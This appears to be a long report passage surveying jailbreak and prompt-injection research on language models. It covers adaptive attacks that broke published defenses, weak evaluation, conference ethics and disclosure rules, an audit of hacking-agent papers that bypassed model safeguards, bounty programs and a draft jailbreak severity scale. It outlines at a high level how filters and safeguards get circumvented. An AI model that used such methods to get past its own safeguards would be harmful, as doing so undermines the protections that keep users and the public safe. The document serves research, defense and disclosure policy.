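"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 defenses and broke all of them. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported rates near zero. The success rate against one defense, MetaSecAlign, was 2% with a standard set of attacks and 96% with the paper's own. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters it tested, let through 71% of attacks.

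Only two of the 12 defenses were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues achieved an ASR of 98% against RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers. Rando's post had given a systematic way to bypass Circuit Breakers as an example of a jailbreak paper worth writing. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten defenses against prompt injection. Although that problem is closely related to jailbreaking, two jailbreak defenses are a small sample.

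Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defense works. Against a defense called MELON, the attack success rate was 76% when the attack was designed without knowledge of MELON and 95% when it used full knowledge of the method and its code. Even the 76% result showed that the earlier evaluation had missed most of the problem.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so a lenient judge can't explain these results. But their assumptions were generous to the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and sometimes had access to a filter's confidence scores. Security researchers often make such assumptions to find out whether a defense can be broken at all, so the results don't show how hard each defense would be to break in practice. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still stop some unsophisticated attackers.

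The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. The participants collectively succeeded on all of a selected set of test cases, while an automated attack succeeded on 69% of them, so a defense that resists an automated attack may still fail against a group of people.

Like much of the 2020 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* carefully adapts existing ideas to each defense. It came out as a preprint, and no conference acceptance seems to be public yet. The authors may not have submitted it or may still be waiting for a decision, so this doesn't show that a conference rejected it.

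Machine-learning conferences have accepted related work on language models. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which ML Anthology, an index of publications, lists under ICLR 2025, re-examines safeguards for models with downloadable weights. ICML's 2026 listings include *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li in which an automated attacker adapts to a model's responses over several rounds. When the researchers counted only the first attempt, the attack success rate was between 0% and 1%, which would have made the models look almost perfectly secure. The rate rose when they counted later rounds with the same attackers, models and tasks.

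### Why language-model defenses are harder to test

In a February 2025 position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers spent a decade on fairly simple problems with image classifiers and made slow progress. They say language models have made the problems less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate.

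In a classic experiment on images, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, and wins if the classifier gives the wrong label. These precise rules make it easy to compare two defenses. They don't cover everything a real attacker might do, but a defense that fails under them is clearly not secure.

Jailbreak research has no equivalent. An attacker can send any text and is sometimes allowed to change the model itself. Success depends on whether the output is harmful, which is partly a matter of opinion. Even what counts as an attack can be unclear. If a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user has gained nothing.

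Finding the worst case is also harder for text than for images. With images, a program can follow the gradient and will usually find better attacks than a person. Text doesn't change in small, smooth steps, so automated search is slow and unreliable, and people still find some of the best jailbreaks by hand. A standard automated attack is therefore a much weaker test of a jailbreak defense than of an image classifier.

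Automated judges can also make a defense look stronger than it is. A defense might use an LLM to check each of the model's answers and block those it classifies as harmful. If the researchers then use the same LLM as the judge, the defense will get a perfect score, because it has already blocked everything the judge would flag. It may still let through every harmful answer that the LLM misses.

One objection Rando and colleagues discuss is that preventing jailbreaks might be simpler than protecting an image classifier. A classifier should call some images "cat" and others "guacamole", whereas a model should never explain how to build a bomb. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard even to define what the model must never reveal.

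Like Rando's post, the paper by Rando and colleagues answers claims of progress by pointing out that worst-case security has barely improved. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues published results that fit this view fairly well, although they tested separate defenses rather than the full protections around a deployed chatbot.

They propose that authors state whether a paper is about a real security weakness or about scientific understanding, and that readers judge it accordingly. A paper about a security weakness can be valuable without an exact measure of the harm if the danger is clear and immediate. For papers about scientific understanding, they recommend smaller problems with exact rules, such as jailbreaks limited to a fixed amount of added text. This approach seems sensible for reviewers too, though a defense that works only under narrow rules may be of little use to a company.

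*Selected Publications*, a co-author's web page, lists the position paper at an IEEE S&P 2025 workshop and then at ICML 2026 under a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. ICML was evidently willing to publish severe criticism of the field, but a general argument is different from a paper showing that one particular defense fails.

### One defense or a dozen

A study of 12 or 13 defenses can support a conclusion about a whole field, so it interests people who use none of them. It also takes far more work, because researchers have to get each defense running, understand how it works and adapt an attack to it. Nasr and colleagues were a team of 14, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and could also draw on their competition. Few academic groups have those resources.

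Breaking one defense is a narrower result, even if it matters a great deal to anyone who relies on that defense. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a bug in the code used to evaluate an accepted defense. Changing one line reduced the protected model's accuracy under attack to 0%. Carlini also found that some of the defense paper's claims were mathematically impossible. When Carlini reported the bug, the authors proposed adding a component to the defense.

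Carlini published this refutation as a blog post, which is quick to publish and may be enough for a bug in one line of code. But someone who finds the original paper in the conference proceedings may never see the post. Schaeffer and colleagues propose a Refutations and Critiques track, which would give such work a formal outlet. They also point out that reviewers have only a few weeks, while finding and proving a deep flaw usually takes much longer.

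A paper that breaks only one defense can still be rewarded if that defense is well known. Carlini and Wagner's prize-winning paper concentrated on defensive distillation, which had an impressive published result, and the paper's new attacks were useful well beyond that defense. Breaking a little-known jailbreak filter offers neither advantage. If only its creators use the filter, a reviewer could fairly ask why a conference should accept a paper about its failure.

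Nobody knows in advance which defenses will matter. A company could adopt an obscure filter two years after publication, unaware that a student had broken it in a weekend and not bothered to write it up. A short public note linked to the original paper would solve this without taking a conference slot.

### Whether defenses face too strict a standard

Zhang argues that reviewers and researchers expect more of defenses than of attacks. An attack can succeed against just one version of one model under favorable conditions, but researchers expect a defense to work on many models and datasets and against attackers who adapt, without making the system slower, less useful or less fair. Zhang calls defense claims "implicitly universal" and attack claims "existential".

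Zhang's examples include attacks that reconstruct private training data from the updates devices send during shared training. These attacks are often strongest in the unusually easy case where each update is based on a single training example, but a defense has to work under broader, more realistic conditions. Defenses can also interfere with each other, since a measure that protects a model from manipulated inputs may make it leak more private data. A researcher may have to check for such side effects when proposing a defense, but not when proposing an attack.

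Zhang also thinks that attacks keep their prestige longer than defenses do. Researchers may still value the discovery of a weakness after the developer has fixed it, but they tend to see a defense as a temporary repair. A published defense can also lose its main claim as soon as somebody breaks it. This may discourage people from working on defenses, even if reviewers treat defense papers fairly.

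However, no change in reviewing can remove all of this difference, because one successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while showing that a defense works takes more than one failed attack. If reviewers accepted the same amount of evidence for attacks and defenses, they would let through many defenses that fail as soon as somebody tries to break them.

Weak defenses can also do harm. Nasr and colleagues warn that success on fixed tests gives "a false sense of security". Suppose a company connects a model to its customers' email because a published filter seems to stop 99% of attacks. If an adaptive attacker can get past the filter nine times out of ten, the company may be worse off than without the filter, because it would otherwise have kept the model away from the email. Zhang acknowledges a similar objection, that more defense papers could simply mean more premature, weak or misleading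 defenses, but finds it less convincing where researchers already understand the main attacks.

The history also raises doubts about how strictly reviewers apply the standard. The 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had all passed review at leading conferences, as had the defense with the one-line bug. Reviewers might accept a useless defense because it scores well against ten old attacks. They could also be too harsh, for example by rejecting a useful safeguard because it slows the model down slightly, but nobody knows how many sound defenses these conferences rejected.

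A better standard would depend on what the authors claim. If they claim that a filter stops determined attackers, reviewers should insist on a serious adaptive attack, preferably by someone outside the team. If they claim only that it blocks jailbreaks copied from the internet with little overhead, a test on recent copied jailbreaks may be enough, provided they don't claim more in the abstract. Authors can make outside testing easier by releasing their code and a version of the defense that people can try, as Nasr and colleagues recommend.

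Reviewers could also reduce the imbalance by asking for evidence that an attack works beyond one convenient model and setting. An attack that works only under narrow conditions may still deserve publication, but the paper should describe how narrow those conditions are.

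## What do conferences require about misuse and disclosure, and what do authors do?

The more models an attack works on, the more a paper about it helps attackers. Conferences manage this risk mainly through ethics rules, which ask authors to consider who might be harmed and to tell developers about a weakness before publishing it. Security conferences have more detailed rules than NeurIPS and ACL, which leave more to the judgment of authors and reviewers. Nobody seems to have measured how well jailbreak researchers follow these rules. An audit of a related field suggests that many authors acknowledge the risks of their work but do little about them.

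### Ethics rules at six security conferences

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences: the four main ones, plus EuroS&P and AsiaCCS, the European and Asian counterparts of IEEE S&P and ACM CCS. In the table, "sometimes" means that a conference requires something only of certain papers, or encourages it without requiring it.

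| | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | ACM CCS | NDSS | EuroS&P | AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Analysis of who is affected | Yes | No | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Benefits and harms | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steps to reduce harm | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Discussion of dual use | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | No | No | No |
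| Coordinated disclosure | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Power to reject | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All six can reject a paper over ethics, but EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give authors only a sentence or two about what they expect.

For jailbreak papers, the rules are stricter than "sometimes" suggests. S&P's disclosure rule is in that category because most papers do not find a vulnerability, but authors who find one must disclose it. ACM CCS requires an ethics section from papers that analyze real-world vulnerabilities and follows USENIX's ethics policy on the details. A paper that jailbreaks a deployed chatbot would therefore probably have to meet much the same requirements at CCS as at USENIX.

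USENIX requires the most from authors. Every paper submitted to its 2026 symposium needed an ethics appendix identifying everyone the research might affect, including companies and the research team. Authors also had to describe the harms they had reduced and the harms that remained, and explain separately why they did the research and why they decided to publish it. USENIX warns that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate.

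Several of the USENIX rules apply to jailbreak research. Researchers who experiment on a live service, including one that gives access to a non-public model, have to consider the cost to the provider and the effect on other users. Before breaking the terms of service, they should at least weigh the risks. They also have to consider the wellbeing of team members, who may spend weeks reading a model's harmful answers.

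IEEE requires an ethics section in every S&P paper too, but authors who see no ethical issue can simply write "None".

The two conferences also set different deadlines for telling the developer. USENIX expects authors to disclose a weakness as soon as they discover it, and before submission unless they have a convincing reason to wait. S&P strongly recommends early disclosure but requires it only by the rebuttal deadline. In the second cycle for 2026, papers were due on 13 November 2025 and rebuttals on 17 February 2026, so reviewers could have had a paper for three months before the developer heard about the weakness. A developer told at the rebuttal deadline would have had about 60 days before final versions were due on 17 April. A paper submitted to USENIX in February 2026 came out on 12 August, so the developer should have had at least six months. Under either policy, though, the developer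 may have no time before the weakness becomes public, because both conferences let authors post preprints during review.

Neither conference says whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under its disclosure rules. IEEE's definition includes "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", which seems broad enough to cover jailbreaks, and USENIX lists jailbreaks among the attacks it wants papers about. But an author who tests only downloaded models, or uses a kind of jailbreak that developers already know about, could argue that there is nothing to disclose.

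### How security conferences enforce the rules

For *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues examined 99 calls for papers from the four main security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, including former chairs. At USENIX, S&P and NDSS, reviewers flag papers that worry them for a research ethics committee, which examines the papers and questions the authors. CCS leaves this to the chairs of its subject tracks. The committees can recommend rejection, but the program chairs decide.

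S&P and USENIX introduced their committees in 2022. Interviewees attributed this partly to the controversy over a paper that S&P had accepted the year before. Its authors had submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux operating system without the maintainers' consent. One senior interviewee thought the paper had only sped up a change that was already happening.

When USENIX made ethics sections mandatory in 2025, the change surprised many authors. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. This figure presumably counts only early rejections, since USENIX turns down far more papers overall. The conference was evidently willing to enforce the rule, but a missing section is much easier to spot than a poor argument. Some interviewees worried that heavier regulation would encourage authors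 to merely comply, for example by asking an LLM to write the ethics section.

For its 2027 symposium, USENIX asks reviewers to evaluate the ethics of a paper's implications as well as the research itself. For a jailbreak paper, that means judging what other people might do with the attack, which depends largely on how severe the misuse could be. Reviewers can learn little about that from an attack success rate alone.

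### NeurIPS and ACL

NeurIPS covers many of the same subjects but makes fewer of them conditions of submission. Under its Code of Ethics, authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. The code sets no deadline and gives little guidance when the owner has no procedure for jailbreaks. Authors must fill in a checklist and consider possible harms, but they don't need to write a separate section about them. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harms, which should make it less risky to admit them.

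ACL Rolling Review had even lighter requirements in early 2024. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) tells reviewers that an ethics section is not mandatory and that its absence does not justify an ethics review. It also warns against flagging a dataset just because it covers a sensitive topic with possible dual use. A jailbreak paper would therefore need a more specific problem to be flagged, such as working prompts for a product whose developer had not been told. These limits were partly a response to reviewers flagging papers without giving any justification, which created unnecessary work for the ethics chairs.

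USENIX could thus reject a paper unread for lacking a section that ACL Rolling Review did not require. Authors who have not contacted a developer therefore have some reason to prefer a venue that is less likely to ask whether they did, although nobody seems to have studied whether they choose venues this way.

### When ethics reviewers see a NeurIPS paper

At NeurIPS 2026, the main reviewers worked from 29 May to 25 June, and area chairs wrote their first assessments between 13 and 22 July, according to the conference timetable. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) scheduled most ethics reviews for 6 to 20 July, with an emergency period until 13 August. The main reviewers had therefore normally scored a paper before an ethics reviewer saw it, and an area chair who wrote an early assessment might not have seen the ethics review either.

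Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS cannot reject a paper. The conference calls the main review the "sole decision-making process" for acceptance. Ethics reviewers describe risks and suggest ways to reduce them, and under the 2024 guidelines, authors did not have to resolve a risk completely. The program chairs can reject a paper that grossly violates the Code of Ethics, but NeurIPS says this is rare. When it has happened, the authors received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

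Ethics comments can still affect the result indirectly. The two highest overall scores are for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, and unaddressed considerations are one example of a reason to give the lowest score. A reviewer who learns in July that the authors never contacted the developer could lower the score. The authors can respond, most easily by emailing the developer.

An ethics reviewer's advice may come too late. If the authors posted a preprint with working prompts in May, a reviewer might recommend in July that they remove the prompts and contact the developer. They could do both and have the paper accepted, but anyone who wanted the prompts would have had two months to copy them. Asking about disclosure at submission would help more than giving ethics reviewers the power to reject papers, but it would still come too late for authors who post before they submit.

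Outsiders cannot easily count how many jailbreak papers go through this process. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors decide whether to publish its ethics reviews.

### An audit of papers on hacking agents

Happe and Cito then audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 about LLM agents that break into computer systems with little or no human help. Security professionals could use such agents to find weaknesses in a client's network, but criminals could use them to break into networks without permission. Happe and Cito recorded what each paper reported on eleven ethical points, had two LLMs do the same, and reviewed every disagreement.

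| What the paper reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measures to keep the experiment itself safe | 49 | 91% |
| Possible dual use | 31 | 57% |
| Public release of the agent's code | 21 | 39% |
| A separate ethics section | 20 | 37% |
| Bypassing a model's safeguards | 9 | 17% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| Telling the model's provider about a bypass | 0 | 0% |

Even among the 31 papers that recognized dual use, only seven (23%) reported a concrete measure, such as telling a vendor about a vulnerability, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to LLM attackers.

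The share of papers with a measure against misuse rises from 15% to 33% if general advice, such as hardening a network, also counts. Happe and Cito's most charitable estimate is 70%, but it assumes that all researchers who didn't mention releasing code withheld it to prevent misuse. Researchers often don't share code for other reasons, so the real figure is probably much closer to 33%.

In most of the papers, researchers kept the agent under control during the experiment, for example by running it in an isolated environment. This protects them and their immediate targets, but doesn't stop someone else from using the agent later. Recognizing dual use did not seem to make authors more cautious about releasing their work. Authors recognized it in 70% of the papers that released code or offensive prompts, compared with 44% of the others.

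Researchers bypassed safeguards in nine papers to make a model carry out the hacking task, and in three more they chose a model with weaker safeguards instead. None of the nine papers mentions telling the provider about the bypass. The only researchers who found a conventional software vulnerability reported it to the vendor, and researchers on three papers told providers about dangerous capabilities they had observed. These researchers evidently knew about disclosure, but many apparently did not consider a safeguard bypass something to disclose. Happe and Cito trace the habit to the two early papers from which they began their citation search, one of which is their own.

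Some authors may have contacted a provider without mentioning it in the paper. Happe and Cito describe missing information as a gap in reporting, not as proof of misconduct.

### Peer-reviewed papers and preprints

Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers through Scopus, an index of published and peer-reviewed work, and the other 19 as preprints that cited the two early papers. On most points, the Scopus papers did not show the better ethical practice that would be expected if peer review improved it. The preprints were about 1.5 times as likely to include ethics statements, weigh positive and negative effects, and recognize dual use. They were also more likely to release code or prompts (68% compared with 40%).

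Working around safeguards, which here includes choosing models with weaker ones, was about equally common in the indexed papers (23%) and the preprints (21%). None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 35 indexed papers and 19 preprints.

The comparison gives no sign that peer review led authors to report bypasses, but it is a weak test of the main security conferences' rules. The indexed papers come from a wide range of conferences and journals, many much smaller, and most of the papers predate the 2026 rules. Some of the preprints may since have been reviewed, and finding the preprints through citations may have favored researchers who knew the field well.

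The audited papers are also about hacking agents, not jailbreaks. Researchers building a hacking agent use a jailbreak to get the agent to work, and they may hardly think about it. Researchers writing a jailbreak paper may be more likely to report the jailbreak because it is their main finding. No equivalent audit of jailbreak papers seems to be available, and it would be a mistake to assume that their disclosure rate is also zero.

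*[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), a larger study of computer security in general, examined 1,154 papers and found that 257 of them (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. This is not a compliance rate, because many of the other papers will have had nothing to disclose. An audit of jailbreak papers would first need to identify those that found a weakness in a deployed system, then count the cases where the researchers told the developer.

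Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will close the gap they found. Authors can satisfy most of the requirements by writing about who might be harmed, and many were already willing to do that. Happe and Cito would like conferences to ask explicitly how authors will release their work, what defenders can do about it, and whether the authors reported any safeguard bypass.

### Two authors' accounts of disclosure

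In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 15 conversations and got a jailbreak in four of them. The independent researcher notified none of the three companies before publication. The paper's stated reason is that the successful approaches were widely known and did not reveal a new technical vulnerability.

This argument has some merit, because developers presumably know that users disguise harmful requests as legitimate work, and a report that repeats the fact may not help them much. But a developer that had trained a model against this kind of attack might believe the problem solved and not know that the attack still works on a current model. Sending the four conversations to the companies would have taken little effort.

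Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts and two of the five test objectives, but offered the prompts to researchers on request. However, the paper lists the model that writes the prompts among the tools it releases. Someone with enough computing power could presumably use that model to write new prompts, which makes withholding the originals less effective.

Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, made a greater effort to contact the same three companies, with very uneven results:

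- Anthropic gave no meaningful feedback on reports sent to its user-safety address in April and again on 20 May. Rivasseau then wrote to individual safety researchers at the company, one of whom replied and promised to pass on a detailed report.
- OpenAI replied within days to a report submitted through its form on 20 May. Its support staff asked for details and passed the findings to the responsible teams.
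- Google did not reply to two reports sent through Gemini's built-in reporting feature on 20 May.

This is one researcher's experience, and the companies may have acted on the reports without saying so. A chatbot's reporting feature may also not be the best way to reach a security team. But if a researcher trying to disclose a weakness could not find a better route, other authors may well give up sooner. Authors can follow NeurIPS's instruction to use the owner's procedures only if they can find those procedures.

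The two cases also show why reviewers would learn little from a yes-or-no question about disclosure. Rivasseau could answer yes for all three companies, though only one responded through its normal channel. USENIX more usefully asks authors to name the parties they told and describe the outcome.

### Withholding prompts and allowing replication

Publishing the exact prompts makes an attack easy to check and easy to misuse. Leaving them out hinders replicators more than attackers, because a replicator needs the prompts, settings and code to find out whether the reported attack success rate was right, while an attacker needs only one version that works. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks both with and without the original code, and the attacks scored about 20 points lower without it. A gap that large could make an accurate paper look wrong, but the weaker version might still be good enough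 for an attacker.

Conferences ask for both openness and restraint. Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who do not share their research materials publicly and permanently face immediate rejection, even after a conditional acceptance. The call for papers is more flexible and lets authors explain why they cannot share something. One acceptable reason is to prevent people from using an attack before defenses are in place.

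This exception fits jailbreaks poorly because defenses may never be in place. An author could withhold the materials indefinitely under a rule that seems to have been meant for temporary delays. USENIX also makes acceptance depend on continued public access to whatever authors provided at submission. Taken literally, this rule requires an author who shows reviewers the working prompts to publish them. Cautious authors therefore have a reason to withhold the prompts from reviewers, who are then less able to check the paper. Letting authors share some materials with reviewers alone would avoid this problem.

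Gated access is one compromise, which Owiredu-Ashley offers informally by inviting researchers to ask for the prompts. This is easy to set up, but the author has to decide who is trustworthy, and might be slow to help a critic or stop answering email after changing jobs. A reviewer who wrote to the author would also lose their anonymity.

Maple and colleagues suggest more formal arrangements, including confidential appendices, secure storage for evidence, and third-party checks. Timestamped submissions could establish who found an attack first, so researchers could get credit without publishing the details. A conference or another independent body would be a better keeper of the files than the author, but somebody would have to fund this and vet people who request access. Strict vetting could also shut out students and independent researchers, who already have fewer ways to publish a replication.

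Authors can also delay the release. USENIX lets them hold back an accepted paper until the first day of the symposium. A paper submitted in August 2025 and accepted that December could be held back until 12 August 2026. If the developer retires the model in the meantime, replication can become impossible. Authors could avoid this by giving a few trusted researchers access immediately and releasing the work publicly later.

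Private test sets, such as the one MLCommons uses, keep the attacks secret, but outsiders cannot use them to check a particular paper.

Authors can also publish part of the evidence. Owiredu-Ashley released the scores and the judges' reasoning, so readers can look for scoring errors even though they cannot repeat the attack. This works well when the responses are mild, but a response that contains real instructions for serious harm needs as much protection as the prompt.

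Whether to restrict access to an attack probably depends on how severe the harm could be. Withholding a well-known prompt that makes a model write insults mainly inconveniences other researchers. A new attack that reliably gets dangerous technical help from a current model justifies restricted access, even if fewer people can then check the paper. A single conference rule for both will be too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

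### Disclosure when there is no patch

Disclosure works best when the developer can fix the problem. With an ordinary software bug, the developer writes a patch and users install it, so publishing the details afterward does much less harm. Jailbreaks can rarely be fixed as completely. The developer can block the reported prompt, retrain the model, watch for similar requests or retire the model, but a slightly different prompt may still work. Rivasseau describes jailbreak findings as inherently complex to fix. They also do not receive entries in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, so there is no standard record of which ones developers know about or have dealt with.

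Researchers have reason to tell the developer about a jailbreak even when no patch exists. USENIX notes that an attacker may find a weakness independently, so keeping quiet can also leave people exposed. A developer who knows about a jailbreak can look for past uses of it and test the next model against it. Some developers also pay for these reports through bounty programs.

It is harder to say how long an author should wait before publishing. If the developer can cut the attack success rate from 80% to 10% in three months, the wait protects people. If three months of work would cut it only to 75%, waiting mainly keeps the news from companies that use the model in their products and could have added filters or limited what it could do. The author usually cannot tell in advance which case applies, and cannot find out from a developer who does not reply.

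A fixed waiting period seems a reasonable default, with an extension if the developer can show progress. After that, the author could publish the general weakness and the results, and restrict access to the exact prompts if they are still dangerous. Waiting for a complete fix would let developers block publication indefinitely, even unintentionally.

Disclosure is harder for models with downloadable weights. The developer can improve the next version but cannot recall copies people already have, so delaying publication will not make the old version safe. Many companies may be running it, and the author has no list of them. For widespread vulnerabilities, USENIX suggests going through a coordinating organization such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. This could help reach the companies, but each would still have to decide whether to replace the model or add its own safeguards.

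Happe and Cito want the field to agree on a common practice for reporting safeguard bypasses that gives providers enough time to respond before an attack becomes widely known. Conferences could start by asking on the submission form which developers the authors told, when they told them, and what happened next. The answers would help reviewers, and if conferences published them for accepted papers, someone could use them to carry out the missing audit of jailbreak research.

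## What do developers and defenders need from this research?

The rules of developers' bounty programs are the clearest public statement of what they want from outside researchers. The largest bounties go to jailbreaks that work on many dangerous requests, produce useful answers and get past the whole system, including its filters. Developers also need filters that block fewer harmless requests, and companies that build products on other firms' models need to know which protections are worth running. Neither group learns much from a slightly higher attack success rate (ASR) on a model without filters.

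### What earns a bounty

The biggest rewards are for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get GPT-5 to answer a set of ten biology and chemistry questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. It presumably offered more for a single prompt because an attacker could reuse that prompt on other questions.

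Anthropic has run similar programs, starting with *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* in 2024 and then *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five, and in July OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward and made the program permanent.

| Program | What wins the top reward | Amount |
|---|---|---|
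| Anthropic, August 2024 | A universal jailbreak that is also new | Up to $15,000 |
| Anthropic, for filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A verified universal jailbreak of the unreleased system | Up to $25,000 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | One prompt that answers ten questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | One prompt that answers five questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | A universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 | $50,000 |

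An ordinary attack success rate is a poor predictor of who would win. If an attack had an independent 80% chance of success on each question, it would succeed on all five questions about 33% of the time and on all ten about 11% of the time. An attack that always fails on the same question would never win, no matter how many times it was tried.

The answers also have to be useful. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype filter, and Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. Many responses that a keyword judge would count as successes would earn nothing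 under these rules.

A winning attack must get past the filters as well as the model. OpenAI's biology bounties require a prompt to get all the answers in a new chat without triggering moderation. Anthropic applied much the same standard to a public claim that somebody had jailbroken its model Claude Fable 5. The company rejected the claim because the method had not bypassed its filters, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*.

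Developers also want reports they can reproduce. To qualify for OpenAI's public safety program, an attack that hijacks a user's agent must work at least half the time. An attack that works on one attempt in 20 would fail this rule, although a paper that allowed 20 attempts per request could report an ASR of about 64%. According to earlier SecurityWeek coverage, the program pays at most $7,500, for severe problems that a researcher can reproduce consistently. Anthropic's general security bounty pays nothing for a report without enough detail to reproduce the problem.

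None of these rules directly measures how much work an attack takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, tries to measure this in dollars by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

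That result depends on who is attacking. Less than three weeks earlier, a UK agency had found universal jailbreaks that unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities in GPT-5.6 (Kahn, 2026, *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'*). OpenAI may have fixed the problem in between, or the agency may have had more time, skill or access than FAR.AI's test allowed. Either way, a safeguard that withstands a fixed-budget test may still fail against a government's specialists.

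Bounty rules are an imperfect guide to what developers need. The largest rewards cover only a few subjects, mainly biology and cyberattacks, and a prize also has to be large enough to attract skilled people. A company may badly need better filters but offer no bounty for them because it can hire people to build them.

### A report that changed a deployed safeguard

In June 2026 an outside report led Anthropic to change its safeguards within three weeks. The company had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers found they could get it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of the report, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals but could not check nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended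 both models for everybody.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain requests. The classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The finding seems to have been minor. Anthropic tested less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but an outside expert was also unimpressed. Lyons (2026) reports in *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* that Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and read the research,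 said the supposed jailbreak was a three-word request to fix some code.

Documented cases of a peer-reviewed jailbreak paper leading to a fix are harder to find. The Amazon report had not been through conference peer review. But papers may have more influence than is publicly known, because a developer can add a published attack to its training data or internal tests without telling anyone. If the developer announced the change, attackers would also learn which methods to stop trying. An academic whose paper improved a safeguard may therefore never find out, and can't mention it to reviewers.

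The 99% figure applies to the specific technique in the report. To learn whether the classifier recognizes the underlying behavior, someone would have to test it on related requests that the report did not contain. Attack variants are useful for this if the researcher tests many of them together against a particular fix and reports how far the protection extends. A separate paper for each variant would be much less helpful.

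### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic says that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious the Fable 5 finding was. It has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Software security has had such a standard for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The draft from Anthropic, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), scores a jailbreak on four points:

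- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a real attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The total sets a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level afterward, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever its success rate. Based on Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably have been CJS-0.

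A jailbreak's capability gain depends on when it is measured. In its draft, Anthropic gives the example of a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero. Researchers who study severity therefore need to state which tools they used for comparison, and readers should expect the ratings to go out of date.

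Publishing working prompts for a jailbreak can also raise its severity score, even though the jailbreak itself hasn't changed. A technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted person reports it confidentially, and the maximum if it is already public. This gives developers a reason to prefer private reports, even if other researchers would learn more from a paper.

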